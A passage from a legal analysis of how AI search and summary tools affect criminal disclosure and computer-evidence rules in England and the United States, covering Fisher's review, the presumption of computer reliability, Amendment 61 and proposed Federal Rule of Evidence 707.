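- how far the defence has engaged with the prosecution's account of its disclosure work
- the reasons for the delay
- the disruption to the trial

The government will invite the committee that writes the rules to consider adopting this list. The list could disadvantage a defendant who learns during the trial that software had sorted the evidence, but a judge who applied it properly would excuse the delay if the prosecution had never told the defendant about the software.

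A defendant who has the source material can usually use it to challenge an AI output, but he may be unable to if software discarded the message he needs. He is unlikely to find out about that message unless the prosecution explains its search before he has any reason to complain.

### The records a challenge would need

Lawal and colleagues want a system's manufacturer and user to provide error reports, maintenance and update records, transaction logs, and details of any remote access or human intervention. These records would have been useful to the sub-postmasters. Someone challenging an AI summary or search would also need records of the software's input and the officer's instructions.

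| Record | What it could show | Why it might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether published test results apply to this case | The supplier updated the model without telling the police |
| Full instructions | That an officer asked only about the suspect's threats | The officer typed them into a chat window and did not save them |
| Files loaded, and files that would not open | That some of a phone's messages never reached the software | The software skipped them without a warning |
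| Original output | Whether the software or an officer introduced a mistake | The edited version replaced it |
| Review log | Whether anyone opened the source | The tool does not record this |
| Scores or labels for every item, and the cutoff | How close a discarded message came to selection | The tool saved only the items it selected |
| The discarded items | What the software missed | The police deleted them or returned the device |
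| Test results and error reports | How often the tool fails on similar material | The supplier keeps them confidential, or nobody ran a test |

The record that survives will depend on the tool. Software that learns from a reviewer's decisions has to record them, and in the process Fisher describes, it records every decision the officer makes. A general-purpose chatbot may leave nothing in the case file unless the officer copies the conversation into it. In R v Gibson, the officer's instruction to Copilot survived, and anyone who read it could see what had gone wrong.

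Investigators must retain relevant material, but if software classes a message as irrelevant and nobody checks, an officer may conclude that he has no duty to keep it. If the software was wrong, deleting the message could destroy the only evidence of the mistake. A police force can avoid this by keeping everything it extracted until the trial and any appeal are over, although it would then hold more private data about people who have done nothing wrong.

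The Home Office did not list the records its planned protocol on AI will require. It should list them before the tools spread, because some cannot be recreated later. Fisher reports that the average fraud case takes over three years to get through court. The supplier may have withdrawn the model by then, and even the same model can give a different answer on a second run. The original output is therefore more useful than a promise to rerun the software.

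Storage is not much of an obstacle. Two thousand 100-word summaries take up little more than a megabyte, less than many photographs. Recording the reference number, label and score of 4 million documents, at 50 characters per document, would take up about 200 megabytes.

Confidentiality is a better objection to keeping a record, but it only justifies controlling who sees it. An officer's instructions might reveal an informant's name or an ongoing line of inquiry, and a list of discarded items might show who had been in contact with a victim. The prosecution can remove such details or ask a judge for permission to withhold them.

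### What the prosecution would tell the defence about its tools

The prosecution already uses a Disclosure Management Document to set out how it has searched, reviewed and scheduled the material in a case. Existing guidance requires the document in Crown Court cases that the CPS brings, and the SFO routinely produces one. Fisher wanted the defence to receive it earlier and learn more from it. He wrote that if prosecutors are keen to use AI, they "must also be willing to do so in a transparent manner".

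| Fisher's recommendations | What he proposed | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 30 | Judges could place the most complex cases in an Intensive Disclosure Regime | Will explore a pilot |
| 23 | The defence would get the document at least seven days before the main preparatory hearing in the Crown Court | Prefers a pilot, subject to wider decisions on court reform |
| 24 | The document would describe the technology and how the prosecution had checked its quality, and a relevant officer would certify that staff had configured and operated it properly | Accepted in principle, except for certification by individuals |
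| 31 and 32 | In the Intensive Disclosure Regime, the prosecution would give full details of how it had set up and used advanced technology, and the defence would have to reply | Will explore a pilot |
| 33 and 34 | The judge would set a timetable and hold a hearing on disclosure, which would also settle what the defence could learn about the software and whether it could have access | Will explore a pilot |

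Some prosecutors told Fisher that they could not finish a full document seven days before the hearing. He replied that they could at least say what types of material had been seized, how they were analysing it, what software they were using and when they would provide the rest. The Home Office worries that a fixed deadline would produce worse documents. But the defence would learn even from a short early account that the prosecution had used AI, which a defendant needs to know before he can ask anything else about it.

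The content matters more than the date. One hypothetical document might state that the police used an approved AI tool to summarise messages, with appropriate human oversight. Another might give the model version, attach the instructions, and report that the software received 14,200 messages from two phones and failed to open three files. It might add that an officer compared 250 summaries with their sources and found four omissions. Both documents could satisfy a requirement to describe the technology and its quality checks, but only the second would help the defence decide what to ask.

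In the Intensive Disclosure Regime, a judge could order the prosecution to add detail. The defence would have to identify the issues in dispute, say whether it agreed with the search methods and propose further categories of material to review. The judge would hold the disclosure hearing about four weeks after receiving this reply and the defence statement. The disclosure officer would have to attend, which would be a good opportunity to question someone who knows how the police used the software. The government will consider how to learn from similar measures that it says Southwark Crown Court already uses.

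Fisher acknowledges that some academics have long objected to this kind of case management, arguing that making a defendant reveal his case early interferes with his right to silence and changes a system in which each side runs its own case. But he also cites the view of Sir Robin Auld, an appeal judge who reviewed the criminal courts, that asking a defendant to identify the issues is consistent with the presumption of innocence. Identifying the issues early also has a practical benefit for searches, because software cannot look for evidence of self-defence unless somebody asks it to.

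However, agreeing to a search method carries a risk for the defendant. His lawyer might approve a list of search terms without knowing that the software misreads punctuation, as the SFO's old system did. If the fault emerged during the trial, the prosecution could say that the defence had accepted the method. It would be fairer to treat the defence as having agreed only to what the prosecution had told it, and to leave the prosecution responsible for any fault it had not disclosed.

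Fisher left open whether the defence should have access to the software itself. If access meant searching all the material that police had seized, it would expose a great deal of private information. An earlier court protocol on fraud trials warned that full access would let prosecutors abandon their responsibility, while defence teams spent disproportionate time and money searching the documents. A more limited arrangement would let a defence expert run the tool on test messages, or let the defence write an instruction for the prosecution to run on the real messages. The prosecution could then review the results and disclose any that met the legal test. This would address many suspected omissions without giving the defence all the material.

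Most defendants would not benefit from Fisher's proposals, which concern the Crown Court, because about 95% of criminal cases start and finish in a magistrates' court. The government also wants to exclude cases that are in the Crown Court only because the defendant chose a jury, unless they are complex for some other reason. That could exclude an ordinary assault case in which the main evidence is on two phones. The plan to extend AI summaries to every police force is not limited in this way, so software could sort the evidence in many defendants' cases without their receiving a document that says so.

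### Who should vouch for a tool

Fisher suggested that a chief technology officer or a senior disclosure officer could certify the steps staff had taken to configure and operate a tool. Police and prosecutors objected to personal certification. The Home Office accepted their objection and said that prosecutors should refer to "organisational wide assurance processes" instead.

A disclosure officer cannot tell from one case whether a language model omits 0.1% or 2% of important facts. A national body can test the tool on thousands of documents and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model. If officers had to certify the tool, their signatures would often mean only that somebody had told them it was sound, much as a store detective vouched for the tills in R v Shephard. Signing could also make them responsible for a fault in settings they had never seen. The SFO's recent problem with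 Axcelerate, its AI-assisted review system, arose when the agency configured the software, and a certificate from each case team would probably not have revealed it.

But national tests cannot show that an officer loaded every file or wrote a balanced instruction. If assurance replaces all certification, the prosecution might never have to state whether the officer did these things.

A critic could say that organisation-wide assurance creates a new presumption. For example, a disclosure document might state that the police used a nationally assured tool. If the defence asked for the search log, the judge might ask why the defence doubts a tool that experts have approved. The defence could not answer without the log, so the judge would refuse the request. The defendant would then have something very like an evidential burden, although neither Parliament nor the courts have imposed one. That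 burden would also apply to software that only sorts unused material, which the existing presumption does not cover.

The government could fairly answer that assurance provides evidence, whereas a court that presumes a till was working has not seen any tests of it. Organisation-wide assurance could make challenges easier than they are now if it publishes its methods, error rates and known weaknesses, because the defence can use them. For example, a report that a tool often misses slang would give a defendant good grounds to ask how it had handled a conversation full of slang.

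Whether assurance works as a presumption of reliability will depend on what the defence can see. If the defence is told only that a tool is "assured", judges will probably accept that the tool is reliable, and defendants will have to find evidence that it isn't. Assurance will not work as a presumption if the defence gets the test results and an account of how the police used the tool in the case.

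Dividing the responsibility would also deal with most of the objections to personal certificates. The organisation could vouch for the tool, its general settings and its test results. The disclosure officer could state which files he had loaded, what instructions he had given and how many summaries he had compared with their sources. He would know these things himself and would not have to understand how a language model works. Kelman and Sizer proposed a similar division for computer evidence in 1982.

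### The position in the United States

Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that offers an item must first authenticate it, which means producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. Three rules are especially relevant to computer output.

| Rule | What it covers | What the party must show |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | Authenticating the result of a process or system | Evidence that describes the process and shows that it "produces an accurate result" |
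| 902(13) | Authenticating an electronic record without calling a witness | A qualified person's certificate that the system produces an accurate result, with notice to the other side |
| 702 | Expert testimony | That the testimony will more likely than not help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case |

The first two set a fairly low standard because the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably accept the evidence. Rule 702 is stricter because the judge has to be persuaded that the expert's methods are reliable.

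*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, found only 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that dealt with authentication under the first of these rules, seven of them in criminal cases. Almost all the opinions concerned fairly complex devices such as phones, computers and satellite trackers. The courts found the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in 12 cases.

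Some of the opinions contrast clearly with the approach in England, where a court starts by presuming that a computer system was working and the other side must raise a doubt. In New York, the government offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages between a defendant and others, with a certificate of authenticity. The judge refused to admit them all in advance because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information. In Mississippi, a court held that data on the movements of a UPS truck was not self-authenticating, because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy.

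The contrast is smaller in practice. The party offering the evidence relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two of the 19 cases. Thirteen of the opinions mentioned another method, in which a witness who knows about an item testifies that it is what the party claims. That witness does not have to show that the device gives accurate results. A study of written opinions also cannot count the cases in which lawyers let computer evidence in unchallenged.

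The American rules also leave a gap for AI. Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so a party might offer AI output without one and face only the lower standard. A proposed Rule 707 would address this. A certificate under Rule 902(13) could also be of little use for a summary. A qualified person might certify that the software had run normally, but would have to compare the summary with its source to certify that it was accurate. Like the English presumption, all three rules apply to what a party puts before a court, so they do not require police to justify a search that discarded a helpful message.

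American defendants have also asked courts for the source code (the instructions that programmers write) of programs that interpret mixed DNA samples, while suppliers have argued that it is a trade secret. For software that follows fixed rules or calculates a statistic, an expert who reads the code can check whether the program does what its makers say, and may find a mistake that ordinary tests missed.

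Source code would reveal less about a language model, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can read through those to find out why it left out a threat. A defence expert would usually learn more by running the tool on test conversations. But the ordinary code around the model could still matter a great deal, because it determines how to split a long conversation, which file types to open and how to handle documents that exceed the model's limit. If that code silently cuts off everything after a certain length, an expert might find the fault in a few lines. A court could let the expert inspect it under a confidentiality order without requiring the supplier to reveal the model itself.

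### Legal aid and expert help

Records help a defendant only if somebody on his side has the time and skill to use them. Fisher found that the barrister at the main preparatory hearing is often covering for a colleague at short notice. Such a barrister is unlikely to have studied the settings of a search tool, even though Fisher wants the parties to discuss them at that hearing. Fisher also noted that firms doing legal aid work may lack the resources and tools to search large amounts of material.

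Directly recommending changes to legal aid was outside the scope of his review, but he urged ministers to provide more money and argued that earlier work on disclosure would later save some of it. He recommended that the Ministry of Justice and its advisory board on criminal legal aid consider whether current fees support that work. The government partly accepted this recommendation. In 2021 it introduced payment for engagement before charge, but it concedes that few lawyers claim the payment. It will look for ways to encourage more claims and simplify the process.

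That would help with early discussions of search terms, but would not necessarily pay for an expert. A legal aid solicitor can ask the Legal Aid Agency to approve an expert's fee in advance, but has to explain why the case needs an expert. A solicitor who has not seen the software's records may be unable to say what the expert would look for, in which case the circularity problem arises again in the funding application.

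The cost depends on the task. If comparing a conversation with its summary takes six minutes, checking 200 of them takes 20 hours, and a solicitor who understands the case could do it better than a software engineer. Testing the tool itself requires technical knowledge and thousands of documents. It makes little sense for every defendant to pay for those tests separately, or for only the richest to be able to afford them. An independent body could test each national tool once and publish the results for both sides. Legal aid could then pay for the shorter job of finding out how the police used the tool in a particular case.

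## Proposed changes to the rules of evidence

Legal aid and independent testing would help defendants to use the existing rules. Some reformers want to change the rules themselves, mostly by requiring more from a party that relies on a computer. Three invented cases help to compare their proposals:

- A breath test shows that a driver was over the limit. The machine is an approved model, a technician serviced it recently, and it is working.
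- A branch accounting system shows a £9,000 shortfall that does not exist. The company that supplies the system has a record of the fault, but the branch manager, who is on trial for theft, has never heard of it.
- A complainant texted a friend that he would probably hit the defendant first. An AI summary of the conversation left this out, no officer opened the messages, and the defence does not know they exist.

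A good rule would let the court use the breath test at little cost, reveal the fault in the ledger and give the defence a chance of finding the message.

| Proposal | Breath test | Faulty ledger | Missing message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring back section 69 | Someone must vouch for the machine | Helps only if the witness knows about the fault | No effect |
| Require a certificate | A service certificate is enough | Helps only if the person who signs knows about the fault | No effect |
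| Disclose system records in stages | The service record is enough | Should bring out the fault | No effect unless it covers search and summary tools |
| Punish people who hold back records | Little or no change | May deter concealment | No effect, because nobody knows about the message |
| Change the rule only for software-generated evidence | The presumption stays | The prosecution must show that the system is reliable | No effect |
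| Draft rules on sections 117 and 129 | Little or no change | Checks what staff entered but not what the software did | No effect |
| US Rule 707, as redrafted | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply | No effect |

### Reinstating section 69

The simplest proposal would reinstate section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required a party to show that a computer was working properly before a court could admit its records. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed this in February 2026 as Amendment 61 to the Victims and Courts Bill. Her clause would also repeal section 60 of the 1999 Act, which had abolished section 69. Baroness Kidron signed the amendment, as did Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Beamish, who had both campaigned for the sub-postmasters as MPs.

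The law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament in support of conditions on admitting computer evidence. According to its summary of the briefings, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), these conditions would guard against another Horizon scandal and would matter even more as AI and deepfakes (convincing fake recordings and images) reach the courts.

In the debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Chakrabarti called the presumption "inaccurate, unsafe and far from future-proof". She argued that Parliament had repealed section 69 long before people understood how digital technology could fail. She also said that flaws can be hidden and that a lone defendant cannot take on a corporation or look inside its system.

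According to the amendment's official explanation, prosecutors would have had to offer "a reasonable demonstration of the reliability" of their hardware and software. But the amendment would have restored the wording of section 69 without changing how the courts had interpreted it, and section 69 never required that much. In Shephard, the House of Lords allowed a store detective to vouch for the reliability of a till.

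In the ledger case, the prosecution could therefore call a manager from another branch who could truthfully say that he had used the system for years without noticing a problem, and the court might well admit the ledger. The section would help the defendant more if the only available witness worked for the supplier and knew about the fault, because that witness could not honestly say that the system had been operating properly.

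Section 69 also applied to both sides, although the explanation mentioned only prosecutors. If the defence found the missing message and wanted to use it to prove what the complainant had planned, the defence might have to show that his phone had been working properly.

Opponents of the amendment could point out that nearly every prosecution now involves a computer. The paperwork alone would be manageable. If 300,000 cases a year each needed a certificate that took half an hour, the total would be 150,000 hours, or the work of about 90 full-time staff. That is less than a third of the time officers spent in 2022/23 on files for cases that prosecutors then dropped. The greater danger is that a sound case could collapse because nobody could vouch for a computer. For example, a victim of harassment might have hundreds of messages from an app whose foreign owner does not answer letters from British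 police.

The lenient approach in Shephard would solve this problem, because the victim could say that her phone had been working normally. But it would also let the prosecution use the faulty ledger as evidence. A revived section 69 could be easy to satisfy or could protect defendants from hidden faults, but not both, because its wording doesn't let a court be lenient about phones but strict about accounting systems.

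Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment in February after the minister, Baroness Levitt, suggested a compromise might be possible. When the subject came up again in the Lords on 10 March, peers expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. Arbuthnot welcomed this but said it left in place the "absurdity" of presuming that computer evidence was reliable. He also wanted ministers to follow it up in the civil courts. Kidron accepted that the minister had a point about how common computers are. She called the plan a "quick fix" and asked for a more careful review of the presumption afterwards.

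The Bill had become law by 1 May. The committee that writes the Criminal Procedure Rules met that day and worked from other sections already in force, so it evidently did not think section 69 had been reinstated.

### Certificates, staged disclosure and penalties

India requires a certificate with many electronic records, and section 69 once allowed one in England. A certificate's value depends on what the person signing it knows. The technician who serviced the breath-testing machine can give useful evidence by taking a few minutes to write down when he tested it, what sample he used and what reading it gave. In the ledger case, a head office manager who had not been told about the fault might certify in good faith that the system had been working normally.

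A better certificate would require the signatory to state what they had checked. For example, they might have to confirm that they had read the supplier's error log for the relevant months, and list every fault that could have affected the branch's balance. Such a certificate would be a form of disclosure, so the court might as well order disclosure of the log itself.

Lawyers and computer specialists made a similar proposal to the Ministry of Justice in 2020, under which a party that relied on a computer would disclose the system's records in stages. A court could begin with documents that any well-run organisation keeps, such as its list of known errors, and order more only if those gave some reason for doubt. The breath test would need only a service record. In the ledger case, the error log would probably reveal the fault before trial. The defendant would not have to give a reason for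 wanting the log, which would avoid the circularity problem.

This is the most promising English proposal for a system like Horizon, but it depends on the supplier keeping an honest log and handing it over. It would also need changes for AI. An accounting fault is usually logged because a user complains about a wrong figure. When a language model leaves a threat out of a summary, nobody may notice and complain, so the omission would not be logged. The equivalent of an error log would be a set of test results for the version of the model that the police used.

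If the stages applied only to records a party relied on in court, they would not cover the missing message. Parliament or the committee could extend them to software that searches and summarises unused material. The prosecution might first disclose a list of the files it had loaded and the instructions given to the software. If those raised a doubt, it might then disclose the labels the software had given each conversation.

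Some reformers also want criminal penalties for people who fail to disclose a system's records. The risk of prosecution might have worried the managers and engineers who knew about Horizon's faults. Some people who would ignore a duty would still fear prison, so Joe Nahal-Macdonald goes too far in objecting that people willing to hide evidence will ignore any law. But an offence of deliberately withholding records would not apply to an officer who trusted a bad summary. If Parliament made honest mistakes a crime too, officers would protect themselves by disclosing everything, and the defence would have to search thousands of football chats for the relevant message.

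### A rule limited to software-generated evidence

The Ministry of Justice's proposal to change the presumption only for software-generated evidence would avoid the worst problem with section 69, because nobody would have to vouch for a phone's reliability. The driver's case would go on as it does now, since the Ministry would exclude breath tests. The reform would cover systems like Horizon, so the prosecution would have to show that the ledger was reliable. The reform's effect would depend mainly on how much proof was required. Accepting a manager's assurance would repeat the weakness of section 69, while requiring the prosecution to produce the error log would make the reform work much like staged disclosure.

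The reform would not cover the message missing from the software-generated summary. The message is captured evidence, which the reform would exclude from its scope, and nobody offers the summary as evidence.

Another option is to narrow the rule according to how much a case depends on computer evidence. Replying to the minister in February, Chakrabarti said Levitt had hinted at a way forward that drew partly on her concerns about "sole and determinative evidence". Such a rule might require proof of reliability only where the prosecution has little other evidence. David Ormerod argued along similar lines in the 1990s, saying that courts should not presume facts that are central to an offence.

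It would suit the ledger case well, because without the shortfall there is no theft to investigate. But a breath test is often the only evidence that a driver was over the limit, so Parliament would have to exempt approved machines or accept a service certificate. Prosecutors would also have to predict which evidence would be decisive. A face match, for example, might become decisive only after witnesses withdraw.

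Peers had grown impatient with the Ministry by early 2026. In February, Chakrabarti asked what had come of the call for evidence, which had opened in January 2025, and said the wait had been too long. In March, Beamish thought officials had put the subject in the "too hard to deal with" category. He connected the delay with the appeals over Capture, Horizon's predecessor. He said Capture ran from floppy disks that could become corrupted, and that the Post Office was again arguing that the computer could not be wrong.

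### The Rule Committee's drafts

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee considered the subject on 1 May 2026. Its members include judges, practising lawyers and the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the CPS. Ormerod, now a professor at University College London, attended as a guest.

According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer was working correctly. They then approved draft amendments, subject to some adjustments, and left ministers to consult the peers who had spoken in the debates.

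The drafts concern Part 20 of the Rules, which deals with hearsay. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) described them in its agenda as rules "to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility". Those conditions are in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, in section 117 on business documents and section 129 on machine output that depends on information from a person. The drafts would therefore not create a new test of whether a computer works.

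The proposed changes could still be useful. The committee's title for the item refers to "hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system", which is a source of confusion. A printout from a branch might contain a note that a clerk typed, the amount of a sale that she entered, and a balance that the program calculated. The law treats these differently. If the rules made a party separate them and say how each met the conditions, the defence in the ledger case would at least learn that the program had calculated the shortfall and that nobody had seen any money go missing, and a good lawyer would then ask about the program.

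But the prosecution could meet the conditions without answering him. It could satisfy section 129 by proving that the clerk entered every sale correctly, and still rely on the presumption to support the false balance. The conditions are even less relevant to the missing message, because nobody is trying to admit anything as evidence.

The committee's warning is a good argument against Amendment 61, which would have applied to every computer record. It is a much weaker argument against proposals that exclude text messages and approved breath-testing machines, because those proposals would not require proof in every case.

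The committee's powers are probably also limited. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) records that members discussing expert witnesses agreed that the Rules could not decide whether expert evidence was admissible, which was a matter for the common law. The presumption is also a common law rule. If the same reasoning applies, the committee can require parties to give notice and explain themselves, but only Parliament or the higher courts can change what a court presumes. Chakrabarti told the Lords in February that her reform needed legislation.

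The drafts did not become law that summer. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October and left Part 20 unchanged. The committee had scheduled further meetings for 24 July and 2 October. By then, the government whose ministers had promised to consult the peers had left office.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

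The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, has written a rule specifically for AI evidence, but the rule has not been adopted. The committee began studying AI in 2023.

One concern behind the proposed changes was that a party could avoid Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony, by not calling an expert. For example, if the prosecution asks someone who merely "pressed the button" on facial recognition software to report a match, the result could reach the jury with much less scrutiny than if an expert had presented it.

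The committee's solution was a new Rule 707. The draft it published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert. Such evidence had to meet the standards for expert opinion if it would have counted as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

The Justice Department opposed the rule from the start. It cast the only vote against publishing the draft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. Of the 59 written public comments received by the February 2026 deadline, three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The law firm Baker Botts puts the eventual total at more than 70 comments.

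#### The arguments over the draft

The main disagreement was over whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department argued the rule "would serve little purpose" because the existing rules already covered AI, and that it supplied a full-page diagram to show how. The department's representative on the committee, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that the problem of AI evidence without an expert had yet to appear in court.

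Defence lawyers disagreed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already offering such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, said her colleagues were seeing it too. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that police use to copy the contents of phones. She said a plain copy might need no expert, but if somebody feeds the data into an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships, the result is an opinion and needs different treatment.

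Owens was better placed than the Justice Department to notice the problem, because a defence lawyer has more reason to object to an unsupported conclusion than the prosecutor who offered it. Her distinction is also clearer than the English Ministry's plan to treat every phone extraction report as captured evidence. Under her distinction, courts would admit the messages easily but still require someone to justify the AI analysis attached to them.

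Other critics thought the draft would make things worse. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) supported the aim of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries but argued that the draft would let more of it in. A rule that sets conditions for admitting evidence without an expert can look like permission not to call one. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* raised a related concern that, once a judge admits the evidence, the other side may have nobody to cross-examine.

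At a hearing in January, one witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that judges should not have to translate the vocabulary of human expertise "into the world of machines, models and algorithms". He wanted the committee to write separate standards for machines. The committee's adviser, law professor Daniel Capra, thought this would create a different problem, because an expert who used AI would face one set of standards and the same output offered alone would face another.

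#### The revised rule

In response, the committee redrafted the rule to cover evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence" and dropped the exception for simple instruments, which many people had found vague. The party offering the evidence must show that it will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, "is the product of reliable principles and methods", and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. This "ordinarily requires" an expert to explain how the system works. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice.

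The draft note that accompanies the rule lists things that a judge would usually consider:

- whether the training data represents the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it
- whether the other side knows enough about how and why it works

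If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown the system to be reliable. The party can overcome that presumption with an expert who explains how the developer trained the system and with studies that show few errors. This is a sensible way to treat language models because their mistakes are much easier to count than to explain.

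The note also suggests that judges should warn juries not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine". English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise.

The rule fits the three test cases less well than this suggests. The redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A breath-testing machine takes a measurement, so it would probably fall outside the rule, which is a good result. But an accounting system that adds up sales is probably not AI either. The committee made the rule more precise by replacing "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", but this also excluded software like Horizon, which has caused more known wrongful convictions than any AI system. An American court would still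 require evidence that the accounting system gives accurate results, though the standard is lower.

The proposed rule might not cover an AI summary of messages, even if the prosecution showed it to the jury. The rule applies only where the same evidence from a person would count as expert testimony. An officer who describes a conversation after reading it is usually not acting as an expert, because anyone can read a text message. The exception is a summary that requires special knowledge, such as the meaning of drug dealers' slang. In the missing message case the prosecution offers no summary, so the question would not arise.

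#### The decision to study the rule further

The committee met on 7 May 2026 and agreed unanimously to keep studying the redraft instead of publishing it. The changes were large enough to require another round of public comment, and members first wanted to hear from technical experts about how to define AI and from lawyers about how a party could prove that the AI was reliable. The committee reported this to its parent body, the Standing Committee, which met on 3 and 4 June.

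The committee planned to hold those discussions at its autumn meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May* lists for 15 October in Boston. That day, Solum (2026) posted the abstract of a forthcoming article by Jeffrey Bellin, a Vanderbilt law professor, in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Bellin writes that the proposed rule "did not survive" its comment period. That is true of the published draft, but the committee was still working on its replacement. Law360's undated news report *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

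Even a revived rule would take years to come into effect. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said in May that a related draft could not take effect before December 2028 if the committee published it that summer, and that waiting until the autumn would delay it by another year. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027.

### Deepfakes, Rule 901(b)(9) and hearsay

The related draft, Rule 901(c), deals with fabricated evidence. A party who claimed that a recording was an AI fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely genuine than not. At present, the side offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine, and a witness who says he recognises the people in it may be sufficient.

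This works much like the English presumption and has the same weakness. Shapiro asked how anyone could produce evidence of a fake if good fakes were impossible to detect. Capra replied that there might be other clues, such as which device a file came from or whether it was stored among genuine files. That is a fair answer, but it only helps a party who can examine the device.

The committee was also unsure whether it needed the rule yet. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake. None of the three test cases involves a fake, so Rule 901(c) would not affect them.

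American lawyers have also discussed repealing Rule 901(b)(9), the existing rule on authenticating computer output. According to the draft note to Rule 707, the new rule's stricter test includes Rule 901(b)(9)'s accuracy requirement. AI evidence that passed the stricter test would therefore automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) would not be enough to pass the stricter test.

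If Rule 707 came into force, repealing Rule 901(b)(9) would make little difference to AI evidence that had to meet the new standards. It could affect the faulty ledger, which would probably be outside Rule 707. Repeal would remove the method of authentication that requires evidence of accuracy and leave easier ones, such as a witness saying that the printout is what it appears to be. The effect would probably be small because, as the Texas Law Review essay found, parties already prefer the easier methods.

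Bellin wants to use the law of hearsay instead. He thinks American evidence law works well for AI when an expert testifies, but notes that no rule directly prevents a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. A hearsay rule would suit that example because the officer is repeating a conclusion he did not reach and cannot defend.

The advisory committee doubts that hearsay rules suit machine output, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. One could reply that this is a reason to exclude the output. Treating machine output as hearsay in England would need legislation, since the 2003 Act defines a statement as something made by a person. If Parliament extended the definition to machines, breath-test readings might become hearsay and need an exception to be admitted.

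### Rules that could reach the missing message

The message would still be missing under all of these proposals, because they control what a party may show to a court. A rule of evidence can influence work done before evidence reaches court only if it makes a later benefit depend on that work.

Suppose the phone that held the missing message also held a photograph of the complainant's injuries, which the prosecution wants to show the jury. A court could refuse to admit the photograph until the prosecution explained how it searched the rest of the phone. The officer might have to state that software summarised 300 conversations and that he checked none of the summaries against the messages. The judge could then order him to check the conversations from the week of the fight, and he would probably find the text about hitting the defendant first.

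This would cost less than proving that a computer was working correctly, since the officer would only have to describe what he had done. But a judge who excluded a genuine photograph because of a poor search would punish the victim for the officer's mistake, so it would usually be better to order a further search and delay the trial. The rule would also have no effect if the prosecution used no evidence from that phone. The complainant might describe the fight from the witness box instead, and the defence would still not know about the message. A duty to explain the search would have to come from the law of disclosure, which also covers material that the prosecution does not use.
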